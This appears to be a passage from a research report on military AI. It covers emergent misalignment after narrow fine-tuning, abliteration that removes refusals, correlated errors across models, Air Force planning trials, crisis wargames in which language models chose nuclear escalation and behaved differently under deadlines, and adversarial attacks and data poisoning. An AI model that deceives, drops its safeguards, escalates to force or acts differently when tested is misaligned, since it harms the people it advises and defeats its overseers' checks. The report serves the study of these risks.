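Fine-tuning adds to a model's knowledge without necessarily filling its gaps. Park and colleagues used public, English-language documents, most of them American, and concede that other countries' doctrine and classified procedures get less coverage. A model adapted this way may have learned how a US brigade crosses a river, but its information about how an enemy does so may come only from the open web.

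The original training data may also contain personal information. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that commercial models learn from personal data scraped from the web or bought from brokers, and that this could connect people's online lives to target lists. Fine-tuning doesn't remove such data, and methods for making a model "unlearn" a record can make that record easier to reconstruct. The worry is plausible, but the cases of harm they cite, Gospel and Lavender, are narrow systems. Whittaker pointed out in Defense One's *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense* that Ukraine could not build a system like Lavender because it lacks detailed personal data on Russia's population.

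Faults carry over too. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, reasoned that weaknesses in a base model would probably survive in any weapon built on it, because transfer learning changes only a small part of the network. That premise is less secure now that some developers, including Park and colleagues, adjust every number in the model, but later evidence supports the conclusion. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared two of Meta's Llama models, one of which appears to be a version of the other that can also read images. When both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

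Refusals also carry over. In their later work on refusals, FitzGerald and colleagues applied abliteration, which suppresses the internal signal behind refusals, to a military-tuned version of the same OpenAI model. The share of questions it answered rose by 66.5 percentage points. It must therefore have answered at most about a third of them before, so the military fine-tuning had left most of the refusals in place. Abliteration reduced the model's performance on other military tasks by an average of 2%.

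### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Safety behaviour can also weaken unintentionally. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing a security hole. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. Scimex's *AIs behaving badly*, a press summary, reports that the fine-tuned model gave bad answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model, and that its answers included the suggestion that AI should enslave humans. Models trained on secure code did not do this. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

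The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6% (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*).

The effect is real, and it doesn't depend on code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. All eight datasets made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. Asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. RL that rewarded wrong answers had the same effect on another model. Strengthening an internal feature, which they called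 a "toxic persona", made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better, so they attributed much of the misalignment to that feature. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of unrelated prompts, respectively.

The effect is more common in some models than in others. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues tested eight open models on thirteen training datasets and found no clear link between the effect and model size. The two results may not conflict, since none of the eight models had more than 70 billion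 parameters and most of the training data were not code.

Domingues and colleagues scored each model by how much its behaviour worsened after training, as a share of how much it could have worsened. A model that behaved badly 20% of the time before training and 60% after would score 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 of a possible 80 percentage points. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, but both of these scores are hard to interpret. The Ministral model also lost general ability, which can look like bad behaviour. In the Qwen model, the training left one component unchanged in 48 of the 64 layers, which may have limited its effect. Deception increased in every model. Training on insecure code also made the models more discriminatory on average. A developer who used only the eight original questions would have missed this change, because the models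 gave no misaligned answers to them.

This misalignment can sometimes be prevented or reversed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping the training early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Wang and colleagues reversed the effect with about 200 harmless examples. But in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o model was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. It passed the usual tests, yet still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when its instructions resembled the original coding data, ten times its rate without those instructions. If military fine-tuning had a similar effect, the misalignment would appear in response to the kind of military prompts soldiers would type.

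No published experiment seems to have looked for emergent misalignment after training on military data. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a hypothetical defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and ends up with one that deceives its users. The tests that developers did run are mildly reassuring. Neither adapted military model got significantly worse on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to popular misconceptions, whereas GPT-4o scored 19.5 points lower after fine-tuning on insecure code. Most doctrine is also correct, unlike insecure code. Examples that teach a model to deceive an enemy or to drop its refusals would be riskier, and even a full score on TruthfulQA would be weak evidence of how such a model treats its own side.

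### One flaw in many units

When many units use models adapted from the same base, a flaw in that base can make them fail together, which is called a common-mode failure. Suppose a decoy has a 1% chance of fooling each of ten drones. The expected number of drones fooled is 0.1 however their failures are related, but the chance of fooling all ten is 1% if the drones always fail together and 1 in 10^20 if they fail independently.

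| How the failures are related | At least one fooled | All ten fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| A tenth of each drone's risk comes from a shared flaw | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| All the risk comes from one shared flaw | 1% | 1% |

If the drones share one flaw, the decoy usually fools none of them, but when it works it fools them all. A commander who sends ten drones so that a few are sure to get through is assuming that their failures are independent, as in the top row. Even a small shared risk undermines that plan. In the middle row, 90% of the risk is independent, but the chance of losing all ten is still 0.1%, which is 10¹⁷ times higher than in the top row.

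Different models make many of the same errors, so the Pentagon's current use of models from several companies probably helps less than it would if their errors were unrelated. Kim and colleagues looked at 71 language models on one public leaderboard and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

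Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems. There were 17 problems (5.2%) that none of the models solved. If the models' errors were independent, this would almost never happen. An estimate based on how often each pair of models failed together was only about 2.3%, so comparing models in pairs underestimates how often all of them fail. Officers would normally ask questions without listing possible answers, and on science questions of that kind, the share that no model answered correctly was 12.7%.

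When one model checks another, the danger is that both accept the same false claim. If each accepts a false claim with probability p and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both do is p² + ρp(1 − p). If p is 10%, that chance is 1% when the errors are independent and 4.2% when their correlation is 0.36. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models with simple classifiers that judged each claim from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared false acceptances only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, shared false acceptances rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Pairing a model with a more independent one can fail to reduce shared errors if the second model is less accurate.

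These experiments used civilian questions, so the percentages may not hold for military ones. Given these results, it is still unsafe to count matching answers from ChatGPT and Grok about an enemy's plans as two independent opinions.

### Should military models start from commercial ones?

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that military systems may need to be entirely separate from commercial models. Their main reason is that armed forces normally require a record of where each part of a critical system came from, so that they can rule out compromised parts, and commercial foundation models have no such record. Developers of these models took text from countless websites and paid people to label data and rate answers. Any of these sources could have introduced a fault, by accident or through deliberate poisoning. Fine-tuning a model on well-documented military data doesn't supply the missing record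 of its earlier training. Khlaaf and colleagues quote Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial models were "not recommended for operational use cases".

The main argument for commercial models is performance. Companies have already paid for the general training, and an unadapted GPT-5 beat every specialised model in Park and colleagues' tests. An army could instead adapt a downloadable model and run it on its own computers. FitzGerald and colleagues, whose company sells such models, point out that in war an enemy may destroy the data centre or cut the link to it, and that secrecy rules often forbid public networks. Running the model locally avoids both problems and prevents the original developer from changing it later. It doesn't provide traceability, because OpenAI released the model they adapted without its training data.

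Khlaaf and colleagues concede that a military-only model would still make mistakes, and that outsiders could still extract data from it by studying its answers. A ministry would probably also need huge amounts of web text to teach its model ordinary language, which would bring back much of the personal data and many of the unknown sources. If every service used the same model, they would all share its flaws.

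Their argument is strongest where a system doesn't need to handle general language. A ministry can train a vehicle detector on its own imagery, with labels from people it has vetted, and keep a record of both. For drafting plans or summarising reports, no one has yet shown that a fully traceable model could match a commercial one.

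## How reliable is a foundation model's advice on plans and crises?

A foundation model can write a military plan in seconds, and the plan will usually read well whether or not it would work. In the best public tests of AI planning, which the US Air Force ran in 2025, software planned far faster than people, and the best tool also made far fewer mistakes. But the Air Force has not said whether these tools were foundation models. The evidence on crises comes from games in which language models played governments or their advisers, and the models often escalated. The games provide some evidence that a model's advice can change with the deadline, the country and the wording, but weaker evidence of how often its advice would be wrong in a real crisis.

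### How a fluent plan hides its faults

Suppose an officer asks a language model for a plan to take a brigade across a river. Such plans normally state how much weight the bridge can carry, so the model's plan will too. If the model has no figure, it may make up one, such as 60 tonnes, that looks just like a real one. This can happen because the model builds its text from words that are likely to come next, and a number is likely after "the bridge can carry". Researchers call a false or unsupported statement like this a *hallucination*.

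A figure can also be real but out of date, since a flood or an air strike may have weakened the bridge after the model was trained. Retrieval helps only if the engineers have filed their latest report and the search finds it.

Models are prone to overlooking conditions in a long brief. An officer's brief may contain dozens of them, such as fuel limits, areas where nobody may fire and the time of moonrise. A model can write a coherent plan that ignores one condition, and nothing in the text shows the omission. If a plan has to meet 30 conditions and the model meets each one 98% of the time, independently, only 55% of its plans will meet them all. To raise that share to 97%, the model would have to meet each condition 99.9% of the time.

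Conventional planning software is less likely than a language model to propose a plan that breaks a practical limit, such as the fuel available. A route planner calculates the fuel for each route and rejects the ones that need too much, whereas a language model can write that the fuel is sufficient without calculating anything. Developers can have a conventional program check the model's plan, but it will check only the conditions that somebody has written into it.

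The answer may also depend on how the officer phrases the question. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) asked several models to respond to a military crisis in their own words and measured how much their answers differed in meaning. For most of the models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could alter the answer more than the randomness developers normally build into a model's choice of words. Some of the recommended actions had little or nothing in common.

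A model can reasonably give different answers to the same question, for example when a river has two good crossings. But if it produces a plan to attack when the question is phrased one way and a plan to wait when it is phrased another, the phrasing has determined the choice rather than the facts. An officer who asks only once won't see that the plan depends on the phrasing.

### DASH-2: fast plans with subtle errors

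The Air Force's experiments are called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In DASH-2, held in summer 2025, six companies and one Air Force team had two weeks to build tools that choose the best available weapon for a target. The developers first watched crews do this without help. The organisers then compared crews working alone with crews using the tools.

In an Air Force test, staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, a rate 400 times higher. Major General Robert Claude, who gave these figures, said that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the errors were subtle. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes Claude's example, in which a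 tool matched a weapon with an infrared sensor to a target without considering the cloudy weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, but an officer who compared only the weapon and the target would see a good match.

In this example the tool left out a condition rather than inventing a fact, although the headline calls such errors hallucinations. An omission is harder to spot than a false statement.

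The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more positive and describes the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". That is compatible with Claude's warning, because people also make plans that don't work. In one case, 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment to its algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%, so one fault caused over two thirds of its errors. Developers can fix such a fault quickly once they find it, but until then it will affect every plan where the same condition matters.

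Henley also reports that two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 30% were invalid, each problem would have about 90 bad options. Those do harm only if somebody picks them, but a large choice helps only people who can tell good options from bad. Reviewing 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take a person 100 hours.

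### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

In DASH-3, in September 2025, AI tools and operators from the United States, Canada and Britain had the broader task of producing courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy vessel. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97% of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's. The AI systems took less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

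The organisers had deliberately made the exercise hard for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, described the conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Most of the participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To avoid months of security approvals, the organisers replaced the participants' usual networks and data with unclassified approximations. They also put the participants under time pressure and gave them about 20 pages to read beforehand, parts of which people forgot or misremembered.

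The software got the same pages, but the company behind the winning tool had standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into something its algorithm could use. The comparison of one minute with 19 leaves out the time this took, and in a real crisis somebody would have to do the work again whenever the data changed.

The 97% is also the score of the best of six companies' tools. Picking the top score inflates the figure, because the highest-scoring tool owes its place partly to luck. If six tools each had a true rate of 90% and each produced 50 plans, the best score would average about 95%. The Air Force has not said how many plans the 97% is based on, so outsiders cannot correct for this effect. However, the effect is far too small to explain a 49-point gap.

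A more serious weakness is that the simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people added effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH-3 therefore barely tested the condition behind DASH-2's best-known error. Ohlund said his team observed no hallucinations, which is encouraging, but a plan that overlooked the clouds would not have counted as one.

The result still has some value, because staff in a real crisis have to combine unfamiliar data under time pressure, and the best tools retained everything in the briefing. People might do much better than 48% on familiar problems, but wars also produce unfamiliar ones. One participant described some of the AI's outputs as "80% solutions" that gave people a starting point, a more modest use than replacing planners.

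Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. Producing courses of action is also only one of the Air Force's 13 steps towards an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps and had an independent 97% chance of getting each one right, only about two thirds of its plans would be free of errors.

The Air Force has continued the series. In May 2026 it combined several tools in an experiment called MASH. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early trends showed much faster decisions but that analysis was continuing. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a later event in which a Space Force officer led a mixed crew. No viability figures from either event seem to be public.

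The public accounts also don't identify what kind of AI the tools contained. Ohlund warned about hallucinations "particularly when utilizing LLMs", so some of the tools may have used language models. But conventional software that tries out combinations of weapons and targets could also have produced 6,000 solutions an hour and had a fault that one adjustment would mostly have fixed. The official account of MASH, Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes Ohlund calling them only "diverse, AI-enabled tools". DASH is therefore evidence about AI planning in general. If the winning tool was a conventional optimiser, its 97% would be very weak evidence about the language models in Maven.

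### Crisis games with the models of 2023 and 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five language models in simulated crises. In each game, copies of one model ran eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, and a separate model described the consequences of their actions. Each day a country could send any number of messages and take up to three other actions. The 27 available moves ranged from trade agreements to a nuclear attack. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 games.

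The table shows the games that began in peace. "Violent" actions exclude nuclear ones.

| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Nuclear actions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 20.4 |

Only about one in 500 of GPT-3.5's actions was nuclear, but with eight countries acting for 14 days, that rate produced more than one nuclear action per game on average. All the models tended to build up their armed forces, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree from any starting point. In some games with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the researchers' escalation score jumped by more than 50% in one turn, with no pattern that would have made the jump predictable.

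GPT-4-Base, the version of GPT-4 without RLHF, once justified a simulated nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4 behaved better, which suggests that RLHF removed much of the worst behaviour. The comparison is imperfect because the base model was also bad at following instructions and saw less of each game's history.

This game had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) gave experts and models the same crisis. The 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president over two rounds. The first round involved a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the second, an American AI weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The teams could choose among 21 actions across the two rounds. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams of experts, in 80 games for each set-up.

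The models were more warlike than the experts in some ways and less in others. They chose more often to hold fire unless the other side fired first, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely to let the AI weapon pick targets. The newer models were less like the experts in how often they chose each action. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

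The experts were often aggressive too. Expert teams that acted aggressively in the first round did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 98–100% for the models. After a de-escalatory first round, the experts turned aggressive 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The gap between the experts and GPT-4 is within the margin of error.

The president's orders were to protect American lives first, then limit damage to the ships, then avoid escalation. Adding these orders to the brief made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. This may have been consistent with the orders, since firing first could protect the crew, but it would have surprised an officer who added the third order to reduce tension. Telling a model that everybody on its team was a strict pacifist, or an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference.

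The simulated advisers also hardly ever disagreed with one another, even when instructed to argue. A headquarters that used such a model to stage a debate about its plan would have heard the same opinion from several speakers. All of these models are now obsolete, and Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to produce better debates.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested three later models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models led rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, a model predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement, and both sides moved at the same time. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns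 in total. Nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline.

Each model took part 14 times, counting both sides when it played a copy of itself. The table shows how often each model reached each level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
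| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the rival. The mildest action any model took was returning to the starting line, which made up 6.9% of all choices. The rival backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves, so they seldom worked as threats.

GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline, and its win rate against the other models rose from 0% to 75%. It would have looked restrained in a safety test that used only open-ended crises. Payne suspects that RLHF had taught it to avoid escalation only up to a threshold, but concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, and other differences between the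 scenarios may have contributed to the change.

To represent accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear move with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times through such an accident, and never chose it. Gemini chose it once. In one of the accidents, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical nuclear strikes and described them as a "controlled but decisive matching move". Such advice would be a problem in a headquarters even without an accident, because it calmly describes what would be the first use of nuclear weapons in war since 1945.

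The models also forecast their rivals' moves, a task a commander might well give them. Their forecasts were fairly accurate in open-ended games but sometimes failed badly under a deadline. With two turns left, Claude once had 3.98 of the 5 points of territory it needed to win. It took GPT-5.2's restraint for weak resolve, and GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. Gemini twice relied on the same record of restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked. Past behaviour is a reasonable basis for a forecast until the rival's situation changes, which is when a commander would most need the forecast.

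### Advice that depends on the country

Foundation models are trained on a great deal of text about real countries, and their advice in a crisis can vary with the country involved. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) compared models' recommendations in foreign-policy scenarios. The models often recommended less escalation and less intervention for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2 72B also recommended escalation significantly more than the other models.

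If that bias persists in current models, it could mislead an American staff by tilting advice on US actions towards force and forecasts of China's actions towards restraint. But a difference between countries isn't necessarily a bias, since the United States has more options for intervening abroad than most countries. To separate the two, researchers need a standard for what an even-handed adviser would say, and *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) is an attempt to build such a standard into the tests.

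### From games to real advice

The rules of a game can produce escalation by themselves. In Payne's game, the side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory, and enough territory wins, so making a concession moves a player closer to defeat. The models could see from earlier turns what had worked. They may have used nuclear weapons so often because they were playing well under a badly chosen scoring rule, much as the escort drone abandoned its transport because survival earned more points.

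The rules can't fully explain the results, because they were the same for all three models and the models still behaved differently. They also don't explain why GPT-5.2 changed so much when it faced a deadline. The differences between models and between conditions are therefore more informative than the percentages in the table, which are poor estimates of what a model would recommend in a real crisis. A real brief can create a similar incentive, for example when an officer asks for ways to hold a town and lists the consequences of losing it but not those of fighting for it.

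A fixed list of moves is also artificial, because an adviser in a headquarters can propose something that isn't on the list, such as a quiet phone call to the other side. The study of free-form answers removed the list and found that advice still varied with the wording. But it measured how consistent the advice was, not how aggressive, so it doesn't show whether models escalate less when they can write their own options.

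Models may also treat the exercise as fiction and act more boldly than they would advise in a real crisis. Rivera and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the models that their actions would have real-world consequences and not mentioning a simulation. That may not have been convincing, since the countries were named after colours. In the Taiwan crisis experiment, the researchers instead stressed to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that the players were only acting a part. The results stayed the same within the margin of error, which suggests that this instruction made little difference to those two models. Newer models may be better at recognising a test.

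This objection is only partly reassuring. Military staffs spend most of peacetime on exercises and hypothetical plans, and a model receives a real crisis as the same kind of text. If a model does give bolder advice when it thinks a brief is fictional, it could mistake a real brief for fiction and give bolder advice then too.

The evidence is weakest on how models compare with people. Neither the 150 games of 2024 nor Payne's 21 included human players, so their escalation rates can't show that a model is more dangerous than the staff it would assist. Real leaders have not used nuclear weapons in any crisis since 1945, but they faced real deaths, unlike experts in a game. A fair test would have experts play Payne's game under the same rules, but nobody seems to have published one. The Taiwan game is the only direct comparison here, and its result was mixed.

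Some of this escalatory behaviour can probably be adjusted. Rivera and colleagues accept that particular instructions or fine-tuning could have made their models more or less escalatory, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) treats the tendency as something to manage rather than a fixed property. This helps a headquarters that writes its instructions carefully, but it also means that whoever writes them can influence how strongly the model favours force. GPT-5.2's response to deadlines shows that the situation itself can also make a model favour force more strongly.

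Unlike a player's move, an adviser's recommendation takes effect only when somebody accepts it, so the harm from bad advice depends on how often people follow it. An adviser should sometimes describe forceful options, so a plan can reasonably list an escalatory move. The plan fails if it recommends that move without describing what the other side would probably do next.

In most crises, nobody can say what the right advice would have been, so a model's failure rate at this kind of work is very hard to measure. A defence ministry can still test its own model by keeping the facts of a brief the same, changing only the phrasing or the order of the paragraphs, and checking whether the recommendation changes from waiting to attacking. If it does, the ministry knows that the facts did not decide the answer.

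## How can an adversary exploit these systems?

An enemy can exploit an object detector by changing how things look, a learned policy by moving in ways that its training didn't cover, and a foundation model by planting text in its inputs or training data. Decoys and instructions hidden in documents are probably the easiest attacks, because an enemy can carry them out without access to the system, by controlling something it takes in. Researchers have measured most of these attacks in laboratories, games and contests, but there is little public evidence of how they work in war, except for decoys, which are far older than AI.

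An ordinary test score is a poor guide to the risk that an enemy will exploit a system, because it reflects the average probability of failure under normal conditions. An enemy looks for conditions in which failure is almost certain and creates them on purpose, preferably when a failure would do the most harm.

### Altered objects and decoys

An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a model fail. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to see could make an image classifier give the wrong answer. A detector combines all the numbers in a picture into a score, so many tiny changes can add up. Suppose it reports a tank when the score is above 0.5, and a picture scores 0.9. If an attacker changes a million pixels and each change lowers the score by half a millionth, the score falls to 0.4 and the detector no longer reports the tank. Random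 changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. Real detectors are more complicated than a sum, but they often respond to small changes much as a sum would.

To fool a drone's camera, an enemy would have to put a pattern on a vehicle that works from many angles and distances and in changing light, because it can't edit the pixels inside the camera. According to DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. DARPA noted that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

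An enemy needs much less knowledge to use decoys than to fool a detector with paint. If an enemy hides 10 launchers among 30 good decoys and a detector marks all 40, three quarters of its boxes are wrong, even if it scored well on every test without decoys. People fall for decoys too, but a detector can flag all 30 as possible targets within seconds. Checking with another kind of sensor helps against both methods, because paint doesn't change a vehicle's shape and a cheap decoy may not give off the right heat.

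### Opponents that win by playing badly

An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained only to find another policy's weak spots. It follows the same rules as any other opponent and can affect its victim's inputs only through its own actions. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated this with simulated humanoid robots. The attackers trained for 20 million steps against victims that had stopped learning, after training for at least 680 million steps against earlier versions of their opponents.

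In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time. The adversarial blocker never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The researchers then blinded the runner to the blocker's position by holding that input constant. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it did worse than before against a normal one. The attack therefore depended on the runner observing the blocker. Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the attack's success, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

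The attack was not always so effective. In a sumo game, where an attacker loses at once if it falls over, the attack worked very well against one humanoid victim but did worse than normal opponents against two others.

Retraining the runner against the adversarial blocker cut that blocker's win rate to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the retrained runner. It won at least as often as the first had before the retraining, by lying down and tripping the runner. They took this change in tactics as a sign that repeated retraining might help.

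### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The robots were not especially skilful, so a much stronger policy might not have had such weak spots. Wang, Gleave and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo is much stronger than any human when it examines about 4,000 possible positions before each move. Their attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at that setting, after training with about 14% of the computing that went into KataGo. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

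The adversary wins by luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before the capture. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from records of the games and then won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

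The ring attack was a response to a hand-written rule that completely stopped an earlier attacker from tricking KataGo into ending the game too soon. KataGo's developers later added ring positions to its training, and the original ring attacker then hardly ever won. After more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the improved program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was longer training on such positions. In the second, attacker and defender trained against each other for nine rounds. In the third, the researchers built a Go program on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, in case KataGo's network design caused the weakness. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won.

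| Defence | Main reported result | When the defender examined 65,536 positions per move |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | 92% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 90% | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% | 78% |

The 56% figure comes from a slightly later version of KataGo than the 92% figure. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the nine-round defender in 81% of games, but in only 4% when the defender examined eight times as many positions. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so a system's success against known attacks is weak evidence that it will withstand new ones.

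### Why good average play does not limit the worst case

Training improves a policy's average result, whereas an enemy looks for its worst:

average = Σ P(o) × W(π, o)

worst case = min W(π, o)

Suppose a policy always beats 999 of every 1,000 opponents it meets in training and always loses to the other one. Its average win rate is 99.9%, but its worst-case win rate is zero. Training does little to correct the weakness because those losses barely lower the average reward. An enemy that discovers the winning strategy can then use it every time.

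Programs like KataGo learn by playing themselves, which makes this worse. Nearly all the weight in P(o) falls on copies of the same policy, which share its blind spots and so seldom exploit them. In theory, idealised self-play arrives at a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and real training stops far short of that ideal.

### From the Go board to air combat

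An air combat policy would be harder to attack than a Go program in some ways. A Go player sees the whole board and can place a stone on almost any empty point, while a pilot can influence a policy only through maneuvers the aircraft can perform. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a simulation in which the policy steering each aircraft observes only that aircraft and its nearest enemy. Gleave and colleagues found that attacks worked less well when the attacker controlled fewer of the numbers the victim observed. Attacks were much weaker between four-legged robots, where the attacker controlled 15 numbers, than between humanoids, where it controlled 24. One aircraft's position, speed and attitude come to about nine numbers, so an attacker in a duel may have relatively little influence over what the policy observes.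 An attacker would have more influence in a battle with many aircraft and jamming. Noisy sensors could also make attacks harder by disrupting tricks that depend on exact positions, and the enemy may lose an aircraft if an attempt fails.

On the other hand, Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should be easy to defend, since Go programs play far better than people, the rules are simple and training already consists of playing against an opponent. An air combat policy has to handle much more complicated conditions. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) ran eight generations of attack and defence on a simulated driver and a humanoid robot. New attacks beat earlier defences, the defences then recovered some performance, and some failures persisted throughout. The pattern resembles the one in Go, although there was only one run per robot.

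Nobody seems to have published such an attack on a policy that has flown a real fighter. These policies probably have weak spots, but the Go results can't show how easily an enemy would find them.

### Poisoned training data

*Data poisoning* means planting malicious examples in the data a model trains on. Attackers often use it to create a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A test won't reveal the backdoor unless the test inputs include the trigger.

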